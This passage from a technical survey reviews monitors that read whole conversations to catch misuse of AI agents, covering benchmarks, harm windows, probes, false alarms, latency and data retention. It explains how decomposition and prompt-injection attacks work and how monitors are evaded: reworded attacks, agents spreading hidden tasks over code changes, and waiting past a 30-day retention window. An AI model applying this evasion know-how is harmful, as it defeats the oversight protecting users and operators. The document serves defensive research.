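Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a checker accepts a genuine record and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts a forged one. If the checker has only the text, then

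$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the texts it receives in the two cases. With $\mathrm{TV} = 0.1$, a checker that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, TV is 0 and the checker accepts both equally often. A checker can do better only with evidence from outside the text, such as an authenticated sender or the provenance that labelled memory stores like MemLineage attach to each entry.

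## Benchmarks of detectors that read whole conversations

Many applications have no authenticated record of where their text came from, and such a record would not help against a hostile user, whose messages are genuine. In either case, the operator can use a classifier to read the conversation and judge whether it is heading towards a breach. Classifiers often score above 0.95 out of 1 in published tests, but the results depend heavily on the kind of attack, where the test conversations came from and what counts as a correct alarm.

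### How to score a detector

Most of these detectors give each conversation a suspicion score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold the operator chooses. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that get flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that do. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful conversations score 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless ones score 8, 3 and 2. The harmful conversation scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

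Each false alarm interrupts a customer or takes up a reviewer's time, so operators need thresholds that produce few of them. A detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly at those thresholds. In the example, an operator who tolerates no false alarms has to set the threshold above 8, which catches only one of the three harmful conversations. Researchers therefore also report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 10%.

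Neither measure accounts for when the monitor raises a flag. A flag raised after an agent has emailed a stolen file is too late to prevent the theft. A flag on the first message might prevent it, but a monitor that flags on so little evidence would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

### The harm window

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, score the timing of flags as well as their accuracy. Their benchmark has about 6,200 traces of agents using tools:

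- 1,165 traces of tasks with several steps, of which 582 are decomposition attacks and the rest are harmless
- 582 versions of the same attacks with harmless requests mixed in
- 1,644 traces in which the agent refuses partway through an attack
- 2,828 traces that continue recorded AgentDojo runs, all with an instruction planted in a tool result, which the agent follows in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947

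Each harmful trace has a harm window, which opens at the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action and closes at the tool call that carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one trace of 72 messages, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, says it will send the email at message 25, and passes on stolen data at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 counts as early, because an unsent draft has not harmed anyone, and a flag at message 71 counts as late. The median window is 10 messages long for decomposition and 2 for prompt injection.

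Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were prompts for a general language model and three used specialised guard models. The table gives results for four of the prompts with Gemma 4, a small open model, as the monitor. The recall and window columns give the best result with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposition: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
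|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 | 82% | 62% |
| Full history, judging the overall aim | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | none | none |
| Full history, judging the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations that another call picks from the history | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that rates the overall aim is the natural design for catching decomposition, and it has the highest AUC there. On prompt injection its AUC is 0.521, barely better than guessing. The harmless injection traces also contain a planted instruction, and a monitor that rates what the conversation contains reacts to it whether or not the agent follows it. The monitor gave 63% of the harmless traces the maximum score, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate down to 10%. When the same model was given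 the same history but rated the agent's current action, the AUC rose to 0.985 on prompt injection and fell by only 0.008 on decomposition.

Reading the full history improves detection only modestly. A monitor that reads only the agent's current message scores 0.904 on decomposition attacks, and adding the full history raises the score by 0.056. Pramod and colleagues tested nine models both ways, and the gain ranged from 0.033 to 0.089. In these traces, many steps of a decomposed attack apparently look suspicious on their own once an agent starts carrying them out.

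The specialised guards did well on decomposition but worse on injection. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.91 on decomposition and 0.80 on injection, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.90 and 0.63. Their categories describe harmful subjects, and none covers an agent following an instruction its user never gave.

The decomposition attacks in this benchmark come from a dataset by Yueh-Han Chen and co-authors, who proposed sequential monitors in 2025. After each request, a cheap model reads all the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of a harmful aim, and stops the conversation if the estimate crosses a threshold. Pramod and colleagues report that, in Chen and co-authors' tests, small models with well-designed prompts beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. But those tests gave full credit for a flag at any point up to the labelled harmful request, even on the first message. Pramod and colleagues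 ran nine of the prompts on Gemma 4, with tool results added to the requests. AUC was 0.84–0.96 on decomposition and 0.50–0.59 on injection, and four of the nine prompts could not meet the 10% limit on false positives even on decomposition.

### Why the timing scores are low

The monitor that judges the overall aim placed its first flag inside the window in only 17% of decomposition attacks. Nearly all its other flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues got the 17% by picking the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the figure was 4%.

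In another respect, the 17% understates the monitor's performance. This monitor can flag a user's message, but the window always starts with a message from the agent. A flag on the request just before the agent's first harmful step therefore counts as early, even though that would be a good time to intervene. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the 17% rose to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that judges actions.

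Fixing the threshold beforehand also changes the order of the monitors below first place. The threshold was set using randomly chosen harmless traces, and the results were averaged over 500 such choices. The monitor that works from quotations still did best, with its first flag in the window 36% of the time. The monitor that reads only the current message did so 33% of the time, ahead of the full-history monitor that judges actions, at 26%. Reading the full history therefore did not reliably improve the timing.

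Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags from three monitors. Eighteen marked preparation for the attack, such as drafting a phishing message or looking up a target. Two marked steps that were already harmful, so the benchmark's label was late, and only one was unjustified. Many operators would be glad to stop an agent while it was still drafting the phishing message. The low timing scores therefore reflect where the benchmark places the start of harm more than poor judgement by the monitors.

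The point where harm starts is hard to identify. Claude Opus 5 labelled the opening of each decomposition window, and GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the same traces under the same instructions. They chose the same message in 27 of the 40. They disagreed about whether an action was harmful, not about when it happened. Separate instances of Claude agreed on 37 of the 40. No people labelled the traces, so how often human experts would agree is unknown. Claude also found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 decomposition traces that the benchmark counts as harmful.

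A single model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's messages and the new tool results in these traces. For the decomposition attacks, it was also given the attacker's goal, which could have left clues that real traces would lack. Pramod and colleagues regenerated 50 attacks without giving it the goal, and the AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. The monitors' scores therefore probably don't depend on such clues, but this test doesn't show that monitors would do as well on real traffic.

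### Conversations in which the model refuses

If the agent refuses a harmful request, there is no harmful action to stop. To test how monitors handle refusals, Pramod and colleagues cut harmful traces just before the agent's first harmful step and added a refusal. They counted any flag on such a trace as a false alarm.

The monitor that judges the overall aim flagged 82–99% of these traces on nine of the ten models tested. It usually scored the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10. A refusal that mentions fraud makes the topic of fraud more obvious, so a monitor looking for harmful aims counts it as further evidence. The monitors that judge actions almost never flagged the refusal, but on most models they flagged 28–48% of the traces because of earlier steps. Their thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless traces.

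Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the operator wants them for. The user did make a harmful request, so the flag helps identify hostile users, but it doesn't help prevent an action. Benchmarks also differ in how they score such flags. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the multi-turn dataset SafeMTData labels an attack as positive even if the model's final reply is a refusal. Flagging a refused attack can therefore raise a detector's score on SafeMTData and lower it on Pramod and colleagues' benchmark.

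### Shortcuts in the test conversations

A detector can also do well on a benchmark without judging the content. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) reports an extreme case in the 1,800 conversations it used from CoSafe, an older dataset. Every conversation labelled as a gradual attack had three user messages and every one in the comparison group had one, so counting user messages is enough to get an AUC of 1.0.

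Mishra and colleagues built a benchmark without this shortcut. It has 1,200 synthetic conversations, each with eight user messages, and matches the 600 attacks with 600 harmless conversations on the same topics. They call the problem conversational risk accumulation and track it with three signals:

- **Drift** measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. The software converts the opening aim and a summary of the current state into vectors (lists of numbers) and computes $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The result is 0 if they point the same way.
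- **Accumulated information** measures how much the model has revealed about each person or organisation, with more weight on sensitive details. The score grows faster as a profile fills up. Revealing half of the listed attributes multiplies the weight by $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and revealing all of them multiplies it by 1.
- **Falling refusals** measures whether the model has become less likely to refuse over the last few turns.

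After rescaling, the default risk score is $0.35$ times drift, plus $0.45$ times accumulated information, plus $0.20$ times falling refusals. This score had an AUC of only 0.598. To catch 90% of the attacks, an operator would have had to flag 67% of the harmless conversations.

The failure was concentrated in attacks that gather personal information piece by piece, where the AUC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. The harmless conversations in that group were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained many names and places. The attacks used fictional people, whose details the name-recognition software picked up less often, so the signal rated a biography of Marie Curie as riskier than an attempt to build a private person's profile. The refusal signal was also weak. It relied on keywords and agreed with Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 turns.

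A small neural network called CRA-Net did much better. It combines the three signals with other features of each turn, and its training penalises it for relying on the length of the conversation. Its AUC was 0.993, compared with 0.881 without the penalty. GPT-4o-mini, given only the full transcript, had an AUC of 1.000.

Mishra and colleagues then tested detectors on human-written attacks. The first column of the table comes from their synthetic conversations.

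| Detector | AUC, synthetic conversations | AUC, human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | about 1.0 | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | about 1.0 | 0.997 |

The CRA-Net scores come from training on different versions of the data, and a variant of CRA-Net reached 0.929 on the human-written attacks. The synthetic scores did not indicate that Llama Guard 3 would do so much worse than the other detectors.

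The human-written test may also allow a shortcut. All its conversations have three user messages, but the 750 attacks come from CoSafe and the 222 harmless conversations come from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. A detector could score well by recognising differences in style or subject between the two collections. Qwen3Guard's 0.997 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Llama Guard 3's 0.695 is poor whether or not the shortcut exists.

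New kinds of attack are harder still to detect. Mishra and colleagues trained a version of CRA-Net on four kinds of attack and tested it on a fifth, with an average AUC of 0.647. When they trained it on only two kinds, the AUC on unseen kinds fell to 0.259.

### Explicit rules and separate questions

SpecGuard replaces the learned score with explicit rules. It records up to 15 facts about each turn, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim, whether the user is asking the model to continue, and whether the reply gives procedural detail or refuses. Ten rules define the forbidden combinations, four within a single turn and six across two neighbouring turns. One of the rules is, in simplified form,

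$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{harmful aim} \wedge \mathbf{X}(\text{request to continue} \wedge \text{substantive help})\big)$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some turn" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next turn". The rule matches if the user states a harmful aim and, in the very next turn, asks the model to continue and gets real help. A harmful request alone never triggers an alarm, because every rule requires substantive help from the model.

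Each alarm lists the rule, the turns and the words that triggered it, so a reviewer can check the decision. SpecGuard can also hold back a reply at runtime until it has checked the rules. Li and colleagues prove that the software applies the rules correctly to the recorded facts, but the proof does not cover the text-matching that extracts those facts from the conversation. As in Ray's analysis, tracking events is easier than recognising them in text.

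On 10,075 conversations from three benchmarks in English and Chinese, SpecGuard had a recall of 91–98% and a false-positive rate of 3–11%. None of the four guard models tested had a recall above 63%. However, the guard models received each turn separately, so these results do not show that SpecGuard would beat a guard model that read the whole conversation.

Li and colleagues also ran SpecGuard with and without the six rules that span two turns. These rules caught 381 more of the 5,666 attacks and added only 20 false alarms. That is a clear benefit, but the single-turn rules had already caught most of the attacks. Some of the recorded facts summarise earlier turns, so this comparison probably understates the value of the conversation history.

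Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, compared guards that judge each message with systems that judge the conversation, using the same protected model and the same attacks. Their own system asks a small model up to four separate questions:

- What would the request actually accomplish?
- Is the user claiming an authority that nobody has verified?
- Is the conversation escalating towards something harmful?
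- Is the proposed reply harmful?

A single bad answer blocks the turn. The table gives results for the hardest set, which has 50 attacks written by people, and for 120 harmless prompts.

| Defence | What it judges | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Each message | 38% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Each message | 44% | 18% |
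| Granite Guardian 8B | Each message | 26% | 21% |
| THRD-style | Conversation | 40% | 22% |
| TCA-style | Conversation | 50% | 14% |
| Cognitive Firewall | Conversation | 14% | 8% |

The THRD-style and TCA-style systems, which follow earlier published designs, used the conversation history but let through more attacks than Granite Guardian, which doesn't use it. Guida and colleagues argue that combining everything into a single score dilutes a warning sign from one part of the conversation. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not show that it is the cause, because the systems also differ in other ways.

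The Cognitive Firewall let through at most 2% of attacks on three other sets, but these samples are small. On one set of 50, attacks succeeded more often with Llama Guard than with no defence (36% against 30%), which suggests how noisy the results are. The test on harmless prompts also provides little evidence about long conversations, because it consists of single prompts and the check for escalation does not run on a first message.

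### Linking questions from separate sessions

These detectors need the relevant text to be in one conversation, whereas Liao and colleagues' retrieval tool is for users who spread their questions over several sessions. It searches a store of past questions for those that might serve the same purpose as the new one, then passes the whole group to a guard.

Ordinary search by meaning is poorly suited to finding questions that belong to the same task. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, which share little wording but could all be for one robotics project. They therefore trained a small model to give similar vectors to questions from the same task. In a test with reworded questions, the model's top ten results included on average 65% of the other questions from the same task, compared with 59% for a general-purpose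 model more than 25 times larger.

Four guards then judged each new question together with five retrieved ones and caught 59–77% of the harmful cases. To measure how much of the loss came from retrieval, Liao and colleagues also gave the guards five random questions from the correct task. The guards still caught only 62–78%. Retrieval is therefore only part of the problem, because the guards often failed to recognise the harmful aim even when given several of its pieces.

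Retrieval also gets harder when the stored questions are similar. In a store that included 50,000 real user questions, the top match came from the correct task 96% of the time. Adding questions on similar subjects from other tasks reduced this to 77%. In the hardest version of the test, the five retrieval models found a correct top match for 88–96% of harmless questions but only 51–62% of harmful ones. Mistakes can also hurt innocent users. Liao and colleagues warn that unrelated past questions could together seem to have a harmful aim.

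### Whether better detectors would be enough

The optimistic view of these results is that most of the errors come from weak training data and badly framed questions, and that monitors that judge actions will fix much of the problem. The pessimistic view is that the user's intent often isn't clear from the text, and that scores against fixed attacks are little evidence of how a detector will do against an opponent who can change tactics.

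The best evidence for optimism is that changing only what the monitor judges and when raised its score on prompt injection from 0.521 to 0.985. Larger monitors also help. The first flag fell in the window for 26% of injection attacks with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and for 94% with a 27-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o-mini scored perfectly on Mishra and colleagues' matched conversations, so the text of at least those synthetic cases contained enough information to tell attacks from harmless conversations.

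But prompt injection of this kind is easier to detect for a monitor that judges actions, because the monitor can compare the user's request in the trace with what the agent did and see that the user didn't ask for it. Pramod and colleagues did not include attacks that plant false data instead of an instruction. In those attacks, as in the invoice fraud, the agent does what the user asked, so the monitor has no mismatch to find.

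The point about intent is strongest for hostile users. If a chemist and a poisoner send identical messages and get identical replies, every classifier that reads only the conversation must treat them alike, however good its training data. An operator can avoid the question of intent by deciding which information is too dangerous to give to anyone. That makes the policy easier to enforce but also denies the chemist that information, which is the loss of usefulness that Glukhov and colleagues analysed. The low recall of Liao and colleagues' guards is weaker support for the point about intent, because a better guard might recognise aims that theirs missed.

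Pramod and colleagues ran a limited test of an adaptive attacker. They gave a language model up to five tries to reword each of 40 recorded attacks per type to evade the monitor. The model succeeded on at most 5 of the 40. Against the monitor that judges actions, with thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate, it succeeded on none of the injection attacks and one of the decomposition attacks. But the model could only change the wording around actions already recorded, whereas a real attacker could get the agent to take different actions.

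When the attacker also controls the actions, monitors do much worse. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Najt and co-authors in which the agent is the adversary. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, with a false-positive rate of 1%, missed 20 of the benchmark's 40 attacks in all ten trials. They also cite work by Hills and co-authors, whose agents spread a hidden task over several code changes and evaded monitors at least 65% of the time. Giving those monitors more history was not enough, but a monitor that tracked suspicious changes as they accumulated did catch the attacks.

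An agent that writes its own actions has more freedom than a user who has to persuade an agent to act, so these evasion rates may overstate how often ordinary misuse would escape detection. Pramod and colleagues say they cannot tell from their fixed traces where a live attacker would fall between the two results. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing SpecGuard's rules could help attackers avoid them, though operators can revise the rules as attacks change. On present evidence, classifiers can separate many known attacks from harmless conversations, but their high benchmark scores are not a good estimate of how they would perform against someone trying to evade them.

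## What it costs to keep and check the history

Checking a whole conversation means processing more text than filtering single messages does, with more chances to raise a false alarm. It can also delay a reply, and it may require records that the operator would otherwise delete.

### Computation

Suppose a conversation has 50 turns of 500 tokens each. A filter that checks each turn once reads 25,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole history at every turn reads 500 tokens at the first turn, 1,000 at the second, and so on up to 25,000, for a total of

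$$500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 50) = 500 \times 1{,}275 = 637{,}500$$

This is 25.5 times as many. For $n$ equal turns the ratio is $(n+1)/2$, so it grows with the length of the conversation. The protected model's own input grows in the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the application.

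Operators have several ways to reduce this. The table applies them to the same conversation, with illustrative prices.

| Method | Cost, in full-price tokens | Evidence it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Check each turn alone | 25,000 | Everything in earlier turns |
| Reread everything | 637,500 | None |
| Reread everything, with cached text at a tenth of the price | 86,250 | None |
| Read a 500-token summary and the new turn | 50,000, plus writing the summaries | Wording, sources, and details that seemed unimportant |
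| Read the last five turns | 120,000 | Anything older |
| Reread everything with a checker at a third of the price, and pass a tenth of the cases to the full-price one | 276,250 | Whatever the cheap checker misses |

Caching lets the server store the intermediate results a model computes for each token and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. If the application edits or compacts the early part of the conversation, the server has to recompute everything after the change.

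Summaries and windows save money by discarding text. A user can defeat a five-turn window by waiting five turns. The monitor could also keep a few facts permanently, such as whether the agent has read a secret file, but someone has to decide in advance which facts will matter. The running risk score that Mishra and colleagues proposed is an extreme form of summary. It takes little space to store, but if it is wrong, the monitor has no text it can use to correct it.

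*Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes a milder form at Parloa, a company that sells AI phone agents. Parloa's guard model rereads the entire call at every turn, but gets short notes such as "SSN verification tool called" instead of raw tool output. This cut the number of tokens by about 40% and the typical delay by about half, and removed examples of real tool output that an attacker could imitate. From the notes, the guard can check whether a caller's identity was ever verified, but in the invoice case it would never receive the altered account number.

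### Classifiers that judge replies in context

Anthropic has published the most detailed production figures. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which in this case covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Testers got past it by scattering a request through a long prompt or by having the model disguise its reply.

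*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then judges the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the rest of the conversation as context. It used 50% more compute than the old pair. The researchers then put a first-stage classifier in front of it, which used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total compute ($0.333/(0.333 + 0.1) \approx 0.77$), so any large further saving had to come from that stage.

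The final version starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it processes text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The software keeps a running average of the probe's scores so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. It stores only this average between tokens, but the model's internal numbers already reflect the earlier text in the context. When the average passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

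In the next table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier version | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
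| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first column compares the safeguards' compute with each other, not with that of the model they protect. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system added 23.7% to the model's compute and the final one adds about 1%. The two sources are consistent, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from an older paper. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the earlier version refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop was about a third.

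The detection results are based on only a few discovered vulnerabilities. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, compared with about four expected at the earlier version's rate. Across all three newer systems, they found 8 in about 993,000 attempts, compared with an expected 19. This is reasonable evidence that judging replies in context helps, although the protected models, the questions and the rewards for testers also changed. There is too little data to rank the three systems.

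These savings are not available to everyone. A developer who rents a model usually has no access to its internal numbers, so only the company running the model can use a probe. Anthropic trained its classifiers for one narrow, fairly stable policy, whereas an abstract for a conference talk at OWASP (2026), a software security organisation, describes companies with many rules that change periodically. For them, trained classifiers need constant retraining, and language models used as judges are expensive, slow and hard to audit.

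### Probes on long text

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They tested the probes on very long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

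| Checker | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long text | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| New probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
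| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long text because it averages over every token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 90 tokens makes up one ten-thousandth of what is averaged. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but the harmless ones still outweigh the request. The new probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so the harmless text no longer dilutes the result.

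Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer texts, because they contain more harmless passages that could score highly. One variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

Better design therefore solved most of the length problem, but not the problem of detecting intent that emerges over several turns. The new probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many as the probe. As in Fu and colleagues' experiment, identifying what the pieces meant together was harder than handling extra text.

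Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for uncertain ones produced a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, so a low error does not mean that few attacks get through. These probes check only what goes into the model, not its replies.

Kramár and colleagues did not test a probe like Anthropic's, which uses numbers from every layer of its model. Cunningham and colleagues cut off the conversations in their probe experiments at 20,000 tokens. It is therefore unclear how well Anthropic's probe would work on a million tokens.

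### False alarms

A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to be wrong about a harmless conversation. If each check has a 0.1% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or about 4.9%.

Real errors are correlated, because each check rereads nearly the same text as the one before. A nurse's questions about overdoses may trigger the monitor repeatedly, while a conversation about gardening never does. The share of harmless conversations with a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the errors fell on the same conversations, to 5%, if no conversation had more than one. The operator therefore has to measure the rate per conversation rather than infer it from the rate per check.

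The unit also matters in Anthropic's newer figures. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. It reported that more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback. A session contains many queries, so a rate of under 5% of sessions is not necessarily far worse than 0.05% of queries. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 2.5% of 50-query sessions.

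The newer classifiers also cover much more, including cybersecurity and most of biology, and many of the fallbacks were intentional. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it could not yet separate the dangerous ones precisely. Retraining the classifier in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

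When misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. On Parloa's test set, the guard caught 91.2% of attacks and left 95.3% of legitimate callers alone, and 97.4% of its flags were correct. But these figures imply that about two-thirds of the test conversations were attacks. Suppose instead that 100 of 100,000 callers are attackers:

| | Callers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 91 |
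| Legitimate callers | 99,900 | 4,695 |

Only 91 of the 4,786 flags, or 1.9%, would be genuine. If the guard flagged 0.05% of legitimate callers and still caught 91 attackers, it would raise about 50 false alarms, and 65% of its flags would be genuine. Lowering the false-positive rate increases that share far more than catching the last nine attackers would.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the operator responds. Asking a caller to verify their identity again wastes a minute, while a ban can cut someone off from a tool they need for work. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans. These figures don't give a false-positive rate, because many people never appeal and a ban may not result from a monitor's flag.

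### Delay

A check meant to prevent a breach has to finish before the application sends the reply or takes the action. If the check starts only after the model has finished writing, the user waits for the model and then for the check.

Parloa avoids most of the wait by running its guard at the same time as the main model. The guard's median time was 284 milliseconds, and 95% of its verdicts arrived within 369, while the main model usually takes one to three seconds. The timings come from only 20 requests, too few to show much about rare slow cases. If the guard returns no clear verdict after three attempts of three seconds each, the application blocks the reply.

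The guard starts before the agent's reply exists, so it can judge the caller's message against the history but can't check the reply. Parloa uses a separate filter for that. The time limit restricts which models can serve as the guard. Parloa rejected two reasoning models, which took a median of 2.9 and 5.2 seconds, although Fu and colleagues found that more reasoning can help a model recognise a harmful aim.

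Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers check the reply while the model writes it, so the user can start reading almost at once, and a flag stops the rest. The user has already received any text released before the flag, so the operator has to choose between holding back a few sentences and letting a small amount of flagged text through. The classifier must also judge an unfinished reply, whose opening may be harmless whatever comes next. The researchers adjusted the probe's training so that it was not penalized for rating such an opening as harmless.

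Checking along the way is less useful for an action. The monitor can inspect the agent's plan as it develops, but an application cannot execute a payment in pieces, so it has to wait for the monitor's decision on the complete tool call.

### Storage and privacy

Within one session, the application already has the history. To judge activity across sessions, someone must keep the earlier text, or at least a record derived from it, along with the time and an identifier linking it to later activity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts.

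Keeping the history conflicts with zero data retention, under which the model's provider does not keep a business customer's prompts and replies after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for customers with such an arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, and a tamper-proof log records every human review. Many customers still objected, especially those in regulated industries.

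In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a different approach, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's current checks for zero-data-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, using text that stays on the customer's infrastructure or that OpenAI stores under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

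Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. The service reached public beta by late November, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

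CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum retention period, including for Fable 5.2, though eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for internal business use.

The history still exists under both new systems. OpenAI requires customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing to set up their own storage, and Anthropic's customers pay their cloud provider for theirs. Encryption protects the text in storage, but a classifier has to read it unencrypted, so the customer must still trust the software that reads it. Neither company says in its announcement where the text is decrypted.

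Deletion limits what a monitor can find. With a 30-day window, an attacker who waits 31 days between steps never has two steps in the record at once, while a planted memory may stay in the application for much longer. A longer window would help the monitor catch more attacks, but a data breach would then expose more conversations. False alarms also affect privacy, because Anthropic may keep flagged conversations beyond the 30 days, including those of innocent people whose questions look suspicious.

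Data minimisation, a principle of European privacy law, requires organisations to collect and keep only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. This is hard to apply to a monitor that looks for dangerous combinations of messages, because nobody knows in advance which harmless message will matter later. Storing a risk score instead of the text exposes less personal data. But a score linked to a person is still personal data, and a reviewer cannot check it without the original conversation.

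All this assumes the operator can tell whose history it is. A user who opens a new account starts with an empty record. The operator might link the accounts by comparing payment details, devices or network addresses, but this means collecting more data about everyone and could wrongly merge the records of people who share an office or a household. If the user moves to another company's model, neither company has the whole history. If someone steals an honest customer's credentials, the thief's requests appear in that customer's record.

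## Tests of systems that track where data came from

A monitor that reads the history has to interpret the text, which accounts for much of its cost and many of its errors. Information-flow control mostly avoids that problem by labeling data for secrecy and trust, carrying the labels along as the application uses the data, and blocking actions that the labels forbid. Whether a payment goes through then depends on where the account number came from, not whether the surrounding text looks suspicious. Pant and colleagues' theorem about models that mix instructions with data doesn't apply, because software outside the model makes the decision.

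### Labels for secrecy and trust

A secrecy label limits who may receive a piece of data, and a trust label limits what the application may use it for. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. When a result depends on several pieces of data, it gets the highest secrecy and the lowest trust found among them. If $c$ stands for secrecy and $i$ for trust, Girrens and Wang's rule for combining two labels becomes, in this simple case,

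$$(c_1, i_1) \sqcup (c_2, i_2) = (\max(c_1, c_2), \min(i_1, i_2))$$

Each tool also has a policy that allows data only if it is no more secret than the tool may receive and at least as trusted as the tool requires.

Suppose an agent has read a user's request, a customer's record and a web page:

| Text in the context | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Public | Trusted |
| Customer's record | Secret | Trusted |
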